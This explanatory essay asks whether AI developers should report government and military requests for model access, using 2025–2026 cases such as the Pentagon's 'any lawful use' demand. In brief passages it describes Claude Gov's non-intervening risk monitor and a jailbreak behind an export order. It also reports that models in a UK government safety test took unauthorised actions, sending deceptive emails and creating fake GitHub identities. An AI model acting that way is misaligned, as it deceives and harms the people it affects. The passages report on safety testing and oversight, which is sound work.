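# Should AI developers publish reports on government and military requests for model access?

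## What transparency reports are and what AI companies publish now

A transparency report is a company's regular account of how many government demands it received, what kinds they were, and how it responded. Google published the first one in 2010, and dozens of internet and telephone companies have followed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now publish them too. Both companies count user-data requests, which are government demands for information about their users, such as a subpoena for account details or a warrant for messages.

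Governments also want things from AI developers that don't concern a particular user. An intelligence agency may want a version of a model adapted to its work. A defence ministry may ask the developer to drop its limits on military use, and a government worried about a new model may ask the company to hold back its release. These are model-access requests, meaning any request, order or proposed contract term by which a state seeks to use an AI model, obtain a customised version, change its safeguards or control its release. Neither company publishes a count of them.

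The figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026 add up to 794 user-data requests. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that in the last week of June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. OpenAI's total does not include this request. Anthropic's reports also have no row for the order described in Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, from the same month.

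### How a request becomes a number

In October 2025 Forbes reported on the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, had been chatting undercover with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and its answers. The government did not know who the administrator was, so it put the prompts and answers in an affidavit and obtained a warrant for the names, addresses and payment data linked to the account, along with the user's other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet in response to the warrant.

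Under the policy OpenAI (2026) has applied since January, an agency submits such a warrant through an online portal called Kodex. OpenAI checks that the document is valid and binding, names the responsible official, and specifies the records sought and the period they cover. The request must also identify the account "unambiguously". OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, and it discloses only the data the warrant specifies. Foreign authorities usually must use a treaty process between governments, though OpenAI accepts some of their demands directly.

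The legal document an agency needs depends on the data it wants. Non-content data is information about an account, such as a name, an email address or payment records. A subpoena is enough to get it, and an agency can issue an administrative subpoena without going to a judge (Oracle 2026). Content is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced in reply. For content, OpenAI requires a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence that a crime has probably occurred and that the data will help prove it. The US statute on stored communications long predates chatbots, but Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that its protection for content plainly covers prompts and responses. The affidavit in the OpenAI case cited that statute, which suggests that the government agrees, although Pfefferkorn allows that the agent may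 have copied the language from an old template.

Officials can make two kinds of request without a subpoena or warrant. In an emergency request, they ask the company to voluntarily disclose data because someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In a preservation request, they ask the company to keep a copy of an account's data, initially for 90 days, while the agency obtains the legal papers it needs to see the data. The company does not disclose the data at that stage.

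National security demands use separate legal instruments. A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand for limited customer records, issued without a judge's approval and usually with a gag order. A FISA order is a secret order or directive under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that can cover the content of messages as well as records about them.

A gag order bars a company from revealing that it received a demand or what the demand said. Gag orders are common in ordinary criminal cases too. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts 1,823 in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of the legal demands from US law enforcement. Microsoft cannot tell the affected customers about a demand while the order is in force, but it still includes the demand in its totals.

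OpenAI counts such a warrant as one request in a table. For July to December 2025, it reported 75 content requests and disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to 62 of them. The table row doesn't give the agency, country or suspected crime. It also combines warrants that name an account with warrants that, as in the Homeland Security case, start from a prompt and seek the person who wrote it. Pfefferkorn expects more of these "reverse prompt warrants". The precedent is Google, where warrants for everyone who had been near a given place grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants the company received. A similar shift at OpenAI would appear in its present table only as a larger total.

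### From one company to an industry habit

New America's *A Spotlight on Transparency* dates Google's first transparency report to April 2010. Google said at the time that it was meeting its obligations under the free expression and privacy principles of the Global Network Initiative, whose members include internet companies. Ballard and Parsons (2022), in *Mixed traditions*, report that two technology companies had transparency reports in 2012 and 71 had them in 2020.

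Much of the growth followed the disclosures of Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor who in 2013 revealed which companies were supplying data to government surveillance programmes. Customers lost confidence, and companies wanted to show how much data they handed over. After Microsoft and others sued, the government agreed in 2014 to let them publish some figures on FISA orders, and Congress wrote the arrangement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. New America, a think tank partly funded by Google, says reporting became widespread after that Act. The dates in the *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025), kept by the digital rights group Access Now, suggest the spread began earlier. Apple and Meta first published reports in mid-2013, and more than twenty of the listed companies, including Verizon and AT&T, first did so in 2014.

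Publishing transparency reports is voluntary, and companies can stop. Access Now was already complaining in April 2020, in *The what, why, and who of transparency reporting*, that fewer companies reported consistently. X, formerly Twitter, had been one of the earliest to publish. According to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025), X released a report on the first half of 2021 in September 2024 and took down everything issued since 2011 under its previous owners.

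Access Now's transparency reporting index listed 85 companies when last updated in November 2024. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, the developer of the Grok models. To qualify, a company must publish statistics on requests for user information or content removal, or on how it enforces its own rules. A developer could therefore meet the accepted definition of transparency reporting without mentioning any requests for model access.

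### The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Both developers report by half-year, and both have figures going back to the first half of 2024.

| Company | Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–Dec 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Jan–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic | July–Dec 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
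| Anthropic | Jan–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July–Dec 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. Pfefferkorn had predicted growth, reasoning that more agencies send demands once they hear from other investigators that a company holds useful data and answers valid requests. The counts alone don't show how much of the increase came from this effect and how much from growth in ChatGPT's use. The counts are still small. OpenAI disclosed data on at most 392 accounts in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million users. Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests about its consumer services in the same six months.

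Anthropic's numbers are smaller still. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data in response to seven of the requests. It complied with both content requests, which covered eight accounts. It also counted seven preservation requests, a category that OpenAI leaves out of its table. Policy may explain part of the difference between the companies. When an agency wants data about a business customer, Anthropic generally asks it to approach that customer first. If the customer provides the data, Anthropic may not have to disclose any.

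Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says why some requests produced no data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data in 65% of non-content cases, 83% of content cases, and only one of its ten emergency cases. It may have refused the other requests, the agencies may have withdrawn them, or there may have been no data to find. Microsoft separates these outcomes for its consumer services, reporting that it rejected about 21% of requests and found no data for another 13%. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explain that an account named first in a subpoena and later in a warrant counts twice, and that a request counts as producing data even if Google objected to most of it. OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories but give no such counting rules.

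The two companies publish almost nothing about national security demands, because US law allows them to report only a range instead of the exact number. OpenAI reports a combined 0–249 NSLs and FISA demands for the second half of 2025, affecting 0–249 accounts. Its report for the second half of 2024 had no national security section. Anthropic reports once a year, after a one-year delay, and gives 0–99 demands for 2024, targeting 0–99 accounts. Its range for 2023 was the same. All of these ranges include zero, so they do not establish that either company has ever received such a demand. Ranges are more informative when the numbers are large. Microsoft, for example, reports that FISA orders for content affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts in the first half of 2025.

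OpenAI's figures on government requests for the first half of 2026 are the newest from either company. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated on July 23, has statistics on banned accounts and child safety for the same six months, but the latest government-requests report it lists covers July to December 2025.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft and Meta have published transparency reports for more than a decade, and all three now offer their own AI models. None of them separately reports government demands about its AI services.

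Google's *Global requests for user information* page gives half-yearly counts of requests and accounts, and a separate page covers US national security demands. Google's downloadable data also includes breakdowns by country and type of legal process and a separate series for business cloud customers, according to *Google User Data Requests*, an independent site that charts the data. Google publishes no series for Gemini, its AI model. It uses Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger as examples when explaining what it may have to disclose from particular products.

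Microsoft divides its figures by type of customer and lists Outlook.com, OneDrive, Xbox Live and Skype as examples of consumer services. It counted 190 requests about business customers in the second half of 2025 and says that none of the resulting disclosures involved content that commercial, public-sector or educational customers kept on its Azure cloud. It does not say the same about Copilot, its AI assistant. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* page lists Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus as covered products but does not mention Meta AI. Google, Microsoft and Meta may well be counting demands for chatbot conversations in their totals, but outsiders cannot distinguish, for example, a subpoena about a Gemini user from one about a Gmail user.

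xAI publishes no counts of government demands. The company now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, and SpaceXSI has a page telling law enforcement how to submit a request and what it must contain. A separate page bears the title "CCPA Transparency Report", after a California privacy law, but there xAI counts something else: users' own requests to download or delete their data, including 229,589 downloads in 2025. Government demands do reach the company. The FBI served it with a warrant and obtained a suspect's Grok prompts, as Pfefferkorn notes, and the warrant itself is under seal.

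### What no report includes

The only public statistics on government demands to AI services come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every row in their tables concerns a user's account, and there is no row for any of four kinds of model-access request.

- **Custom models.** A custom model is a version trained or configured for one customer, for example to refuse less often when it handles classified material. No developer reports how many governments have asked for one, or how many it has built.
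- **Changed safeguards.** A state may ask a developer to loosen the restrictions on a model, or to tighten them, for itself or for everyone.
- **Military terms.** These include an any lawful use clause, a contract term letting the military use a model for every legal purpose, without further limits set by the developer.
- **Delays to release.** A government may ask a company to postpone a model or to limit who can use it. It may also ask for pre-release testing, in which officials examine a model before the public can use it.

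Existing report formats have no natural place for government and military requests for model access. OpenAI's procedure for user data requests is designed for legal documents that include an official's name, an account and a date range. A ministry that wants different contract terms negotiates for them, and may never make a formal demand.

OpenAI already has a procedure for government requests to remove or restrict content, which do not seek user data. The company requires a written request from an official address that explains the legal basis, and it weighs the effect on users' human rights before deciding. Its policy contains no equivalent procedure for government requests to change the model itself.

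Alongside its counts of requests, Microsoft states in its report that it does not give any government its encryption keys or direct access to customer data. An AI developer could similarly state that it gives no government altered models and has no unpublished military terms, if that were true and the law allowed it to say so. The government-request reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such statement.

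## What governments have asked of AI developers, and how it became known

No developer counts model-access requests, but at least sixteen cases have become public through company announcements, government announcements, leaks to reporters and court filings.

The cases differ in how free the developer was to refuse. A developer that declines to sell a model to an agency loses only the sale. It can also lawfully refuse an informal request, but the officials who ask may control its contracts or exports, so refusing could hurt its business. When officials make a threat, they state the consequences of refusing in advance. A company that receives a binding order must comply or go to court.

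Governments can seek the same thing in different ways. In June 2026 the US government issued an order restricting access to Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to restrict access to its own, and OpenAI did so. A case can also change form over time. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a contract negotiation, turned into a threat, and ended with penalties and two lawsuits.

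### Custom models and military contracts

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of custom models for national security work. Both dates come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the department. Anthropic announced Claude Gov on June 5, 2025, about three months after the department started using it. According to The Washington Times (2025), Anthropic said that the models refuse less often when they handle classified material, and that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed them.

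The lawsuit revealed how Claude Gov differs from the commercial product. Anthropic trains both to behave reliably, but commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic cannot enforce those limits technically or directly see how the military uses its models. Because the limits existed only as contract terms, the Pentagon could seek their removal without asking for any change to the model.

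A smaller case is on record because government lawyers raised it in their briefs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partner companies so the agency could use the model for its work. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

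Military contracts usually became public faster, because the Pentagon announced them. In July 2025 it made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement runs for two years. The government's spending database is an incomplete record of such deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the only Anthropic contract on USAspending.gov is an $18,960 award from the State Department. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, jointly announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

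The Pentagon also runs an internal AI platform called GenAI.mil. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join it (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*). OpenAI announced in early February that service members would get a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for unclassified tasks.

As of May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, for more tightly restricted information. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", the only part of their wording that was public when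 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about them in July. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies had published the agreements by then.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would cover the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

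Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a separate reason for each refusal. He was concerned that much surveillance is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life on a huge scale. A clause limited only by law would permit that. He also objected to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, because current models are not reliable enough. He did not rule out such weapons for the future and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer.

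The demand soon extended beyond Anthropic. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" wording go into every department contract for AI services. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Klepper and colleagues that Google, Meta and xAI had been willing to comply.

Neither side had announced the original demand. Reporters described the two positions in January and February, at least a month after the talks began, citing "people familiar with the matter". On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Klepper and colleagues reported the ultimatum that afternoon,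 citing an anonymous source. In a public statement two days later, Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

Hegseth chose the designation. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Both men made their announcements on social media. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4.

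The court record contains some things that neither side had announced. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The record also includes Michael's account of a December 4 meeting, where he said Anthropic told the Pentagon it could phone in real time to seek an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael later cited this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The judge treated it as an offer to relax the policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

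The government kept seeking Anthropic's models during the dispute. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before offering it outside the company.

### The court rulings so far

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The results conflict.

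In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law in the case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

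Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, in violation of the First Amendment. Her main evidence was Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the government would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while granting the company a top-secret clearance. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

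The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation. In its order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the court described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

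The courts therefore disagree about what the government was reacting to, which matters to any company considering whether to publish such a demand. In Lin's reading, Anthropic was punished for describing the dispute in public. The D.C. Circuit thought the refusal alone was enough to explain the government's response, and by that reading a company that refused quietly would have run the same risk.

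The Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems for now, but Hegseth's wider ban on contractors remains blocked. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

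### What OpenAI published about its own agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which describes the deal and quotes some of the contract. This is the most detailed account any developer has volunteered of its terms with a military.

The quoted wording lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which is close to what Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says the deal protects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. To protect them, it relies partly on the contract and partly on how it supplies the models. The models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances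 stay involved. OpenAI says this lets it check for itself that the Pentagon is respecting the limits. Anthropic could not monitor the use of Claude Gov in this way.

The contract wording is narrower than the limits OpenAI describes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid that use. OpenAI responds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, and that its cloud-only deal rules this out. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the terms.

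The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2 OpenAI announced an added ban on intentionally using the system to spy on Americans inside the country. The ban also covers tracking people with commercially purchased data, which Amodei had described as legal and dangerous. Defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at the deal, but OpenAI did not say whether this influenced the revision.

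Amodei described what the Pentagon wanted and what Anthropic refused, but quoted almost no contract text. OpenAI published contract text but did not say what the Pentagon had first asked for, or whether OpenAI had turned anything down. For example, it said it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off", but not whether anyone had requested them. OpenAI also said its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's. Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. Outsiders would need to see both contracts to settle the disagreement.

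### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a related model, Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the directive's instruction to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

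Anthropic announced the order the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official then confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that the government had not published the order. The public therefore relied on Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic could hardly have kept the order secret, since every customer of the two models had just lost access.

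The stated reason was national security, and the specific worry was apparently a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. RUSI reports that Anthropic and the government disagreed about how to assess the jailbreak. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The two sides had negotiated for eighteen days out of public view, which five senators complained about in a letter (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

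### The request to limit GPT-5.6

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

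The request became public through a leak. On June 25 The Information, a technology news site, described a memo that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent to employees, and Axios published its own account the same day. By then OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release for at least thirteen days, starting before Anthropic cut off its models. OpenAI confirmed the request in a blog post on June 26.

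OpenAI complied, but said in the post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The company did not answer when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied with a request that had no legal force.

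OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it was deciding while a competitor's newest models were offline by government order. RUSI points out that a government can order an AI company to do what it has invited the company to do voluntarily. Officials may also ask informally for changes to a model. The senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for "stipulated modifications" that it communicates to developers, formally or informally, although no such modification is publicly documented.

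### Testing before release

The request to OpenAI followed a preview of GPT-5.6 for federal agencies. Developers had already been giving the government early access to their models. Under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to limited safety testing. On May 5, 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to pre-release testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the models for cybersecurity and other national security risks. The agreements do not let the center block a release.

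On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a broader voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models count, using tests that the government may classify. Leading developers agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting on August 4. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework.

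Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters. A developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees may have only limited access to it. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said it does not clearly define either condition. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer models with government approval, and they cannot find out from any public document whether their own models would qualify.

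### Cases outside the United States

In the clearest foreign case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 after switching off key filters that block dangerous cyber activity. The institute itself revealed this within about a month, when it explained how the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan says these included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Although the purpose was to find out how dangerous the models were, this was still a government using models with changed safeguards.

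The EU AI Act publicly sets out what the EU's AI Office can require of developers. The Office can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts to evaluate them. RUSI contrasts this with the American order, whose threshold is classified, but gives no example of the Office using its power to evaluate a model.

The small number of known foreign cases is weak evidence that other governments ask for less. When a ministry deals privately with a developer in its own country, the public usually learns of it only if one of them discloses it.

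### Who made the requests public

The table sorts the sixteen cases by who first made them public. It counts a group of similar agreements as one case and leaves out the designation of Anthropic, which was a penalty for refusing a request.

| First made public by | Cases | What they were, and how soon they became public |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 4 | Claude Gov (about three months after Pentagon use began); custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil (delay unknown); OpenAI's classified agreement (one day); the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (same day) |
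| The government | 5 | July 2025 contracts (same summer); Grok on GenAI.mil (delay unknown); May 2026 classified-network agreements (same month); review under Executive Order 14409 (existence announced, terms unpublished); UK tests with filters off (about a month) |
| Both together | 1 | Claude Gov for all three branches of government (delay unknown) |
| The press | 4 | Any lawful use demand to Anthropic (at least a month); Hegseth's ultimatum (same day); Mythos at the NSA and NASA (delay unknown); request to limit GPT-5.6 (at least thirteen days after talks began) |
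| A court case | 1 | Changes to let the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use Claude (months) |
| Unclear | 1 | Pre-release testing agreements |

Companies and governments mostly announced deals they had already agreed on. Reporters uncovered four cases, three of which involved officials pressing a company to accept something it did not want. The main exception to this pattern is the June order, which Anthropic itself disclosed after cutting off its customers.

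The table includes only cases that became public, so it cannot show how common such requests are or how often developers agree to them. Requests that a company granted quietly are the most likely to be missing, because neither side had a reason to disclose them.

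## The case for publishing

A regular report would have to count the requests that a company granted quietly as well as those it fought over in public. Few people have proposed one. Most advocates of transparency reports want better figures on user data and content removal, and most people who want to know what governments ask of AI developers have looked for other ways to find out. The case for publishing therefore has to draw on arguments that different people made for related purposes.

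### Who has asked for what

Digital rights groups have wanted fuller reports on user data for more than a decade. In 2015, a coalition led by three such groups asked technology companies to explain how they decide whether a request is legal (Ross, 2026, *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*). One of the three, Bolo Bhi, relies on company reports in Pakistan when it sues officials who misuse their power to demand user data. Pfefferkorn wants to know whether OpenAI has ever gone to court to lift a gag order on a demand for user data, and whether Altman's ties to the Trump administration affect how the company answers such demands from federal agencies.

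A smaller group has asked for disclosure about models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on how much they disclose, asks for the five largest government contracts for the use of a model. The answers would cover only agreements, so requests that a developer turned down would not appear.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* goes further. It warns that a few people could use AI to seize power over a country, and it aims to have enough outsiders know about government use to notice an attempt in time. Developers would disclose who uses their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. For military uses, they would give the information to trusted outsiders and publish a redacted version. They would do the same with the model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. A redacted specification for Claude Gov could show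 how Anthropic adapted the model for national security work, but not whether officials had asked for further changes.

Some employees want their companies to be more open with them about government contracts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, groups of workers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon demanded information about their employers' contracts with Homeland Security and immigration agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that, after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI staff and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

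Common Cause (2026) and two other advocacy groups sought much of the information a report on model access would contain, including the terms under negotiation and assessments of the capabilities the Pentagon was requesting. But they asked congressional committees to obtain the documents and to make the Pentagon report regularly to Congress.

### The Global Network Initiative and the missing categories

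The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose principles helped prompt Google's first report, has come closer than any other organisation to asking for model-access reports. In 2025 GNI's working group on AI studied how governments influence the technology. Google and Meta were members of the working group, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* divides government influence on AI into five types: binding rules, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement and informal pressure. Each can affect the infrastructure behind AI, the development of models or their deployment. The disputes of 2026 came after the brief but fit its categories well. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a binding export control, the demand for "any lawful use" came through procurement, and the request to limit GPT-5.6 was informal. GNI also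 warned that governments can "jawbone" developers into changing their models by threatening regulation or withholding benefits.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) recommended that companies disclose government interventions "where feasible" and keep records of them. It also told companies to decide in advance how to respond when officials fail to put a demand in writing, but it did not specify what companies should publish about such demands.

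Ross, who works for GNI, returned to the subject in August 2026 after a meeting of its members and outside experts. Participants wanted guidance on reporting for different kinds of technology, which Ross thought especially relevant now that OpenAI and Anthropic report on government demands. Ross observed that current reports don't seem to cover, for example, whether a government tried to demand changes to training data or to guardrails, the restrictions on what an AI model will do. Ross did not draft reporting categories to fill this gap.

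Both examples reflect GNI's purpose of protecting users' freedom of expression and privacy. A government that gets a developer to change its training data or guardrails may change what every user can ask or read. Military contracts affect ordinary users less directly, and Ross does not mention them. A developer that added categories only for these two examples might still have nowhere to report the "any lawful use" demand, which concerned contract terms.

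### The company may be the only source

The most direct argument for publishing starts from government secrecy:

1. Governments do not disclose most of their requests for models.
2. Often the only other party that knows about a request is the company that received it.
3. People need to know what their government is asking for before they can object to it.

Companies should publish the requests because the public may otherwise never learn of them. Ross argues that company reports on demands for user data remain essential because governments rarely disclose those demands themselves. Ross notes a few exceptions, such as the Nordic countries, and adds that the US judiciary recently decided to disclose, starting in 2029, when judges authorise wiretaps that use spyware.

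There is good evidence of similar secrecy about AI. US agencies listed more than 3,000 uses of AI in their inventories for 2025, but the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department are exempt, as *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon's announcement of its classified-network agreements gave "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies shared policy groups' concern about how little the government was disclosing as it intervened in the release of new models.

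Companies are not always the only source, however, as reporters and a court case revealed five of the sixteen known requests. The Intercept (2026) also used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain what appeared to be OpenAI's Pentagon contract, including a clause on "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon's lawyers confirmed that the document was accurate, but the Pentagon later said that it had released the document in error and that it might be a draft. A persistent news outlet can therefore obtain a document from a government and still not know whether it is the version OpenAI signed, which OpenAI does know.

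A company's own announcements can leave the same doubt. In March, Altman said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not released the contract. Without it, outsiders could not tell whether the promise was binding.

The argument assumes that the law lets companies say something useful about the requests they receive, and that governments have to request access in the first place. Ross describes "direct access" arrangements in which authorities tap a company's data streams without making a request, so the company has nothing to count. Similarly, once the military runs Claude on its own systems, it can put the model to a new use without telling Anthropic.

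### Officials who expect publicity may ask for less

Publication might also change what governments request in the first place:

1. Some requests would embarrass the officials who make them, or provoke opposition from legislators, courts or voters.
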